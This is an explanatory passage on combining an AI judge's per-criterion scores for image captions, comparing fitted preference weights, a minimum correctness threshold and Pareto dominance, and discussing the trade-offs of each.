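A developer can instead estimate the weights from people's overall choices. For two texts A and B, a common model is

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ a_c d_c))

Here d_c is A's score minus B's score on criterion c. Fitting finds the weights a_c that best predict the observed choices. Cao and colleagues corrected their text judges in a similar way.

This method is sensible for predicting what people will choose, and it can correct for a judge whose scores on one criterion are unreliable. If a judge's correctness scores are mostly noise, for instance, they won't help predict the choices and will receive little weight. But the developer may then take the low weight to mean that people don't care about correctness.

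Fitting the weights to people's overall ratings also has the usual problems of regression. If annotators missed invented objects, the formula learns to reward detail, and if the criteria are closely related, the weights become unstable.

#### A minimum level of correctness

Unlike a weighted average, a minimum correctness score prevents fluency or completeness from compensating for serious errors. The metric first rejects texts that score below the minimum and then ranks the rest by their total score. In the example, a minimum of 3 removes the caption with the invented crowd.

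The right threshold depends on the use, but an overly strict one favours vague texts. With a minimum of 5, for example, only "Vehicle outdoors" remains. Completeness may therefore need its own minimum, especially in training.

Thresholds also turn small scoring errors into large changes of rank. Suppose captions that score below 3 for correctness are rejected, and a caption deserves 3.5. If the judge's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, that caption will be rejected about 27 percent of the time. A developer could send captions near the threshold to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. A plain threshold is also a weak training reward because it doesn't distinguish a caption with one serious error from a caption with five.

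#### No total

The remaining option is to report the scores side by side. One text then counts as better overall only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, a rule known as Pareto dominance. None of the three captions above dominates another, so the rule doesn't rank them.

Ranking one text above another only when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none avoids choosing weights, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. In Multi-Crit's open-ended part, this rule would rank only the 31.1 percent of pairs without a conflict between criteria. The share should be higher when one system is much better than the other. The rule is also sensitive to noise, because a tiny difference on one criterion can leave a pair unranked. A developer can reduce this problem by ignoring differences smaller than the judge's usual error.

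Developers who need a single training reward can't use separate scores directly, but they can record them during training and stop if completeness or fluency rises while correctness falls. People choosing between finished systems often don't need a combined score. If one model invents fewer objects and another describes more of the scene, a buyer who knows what the descriptions are for can decide which difference matters more.
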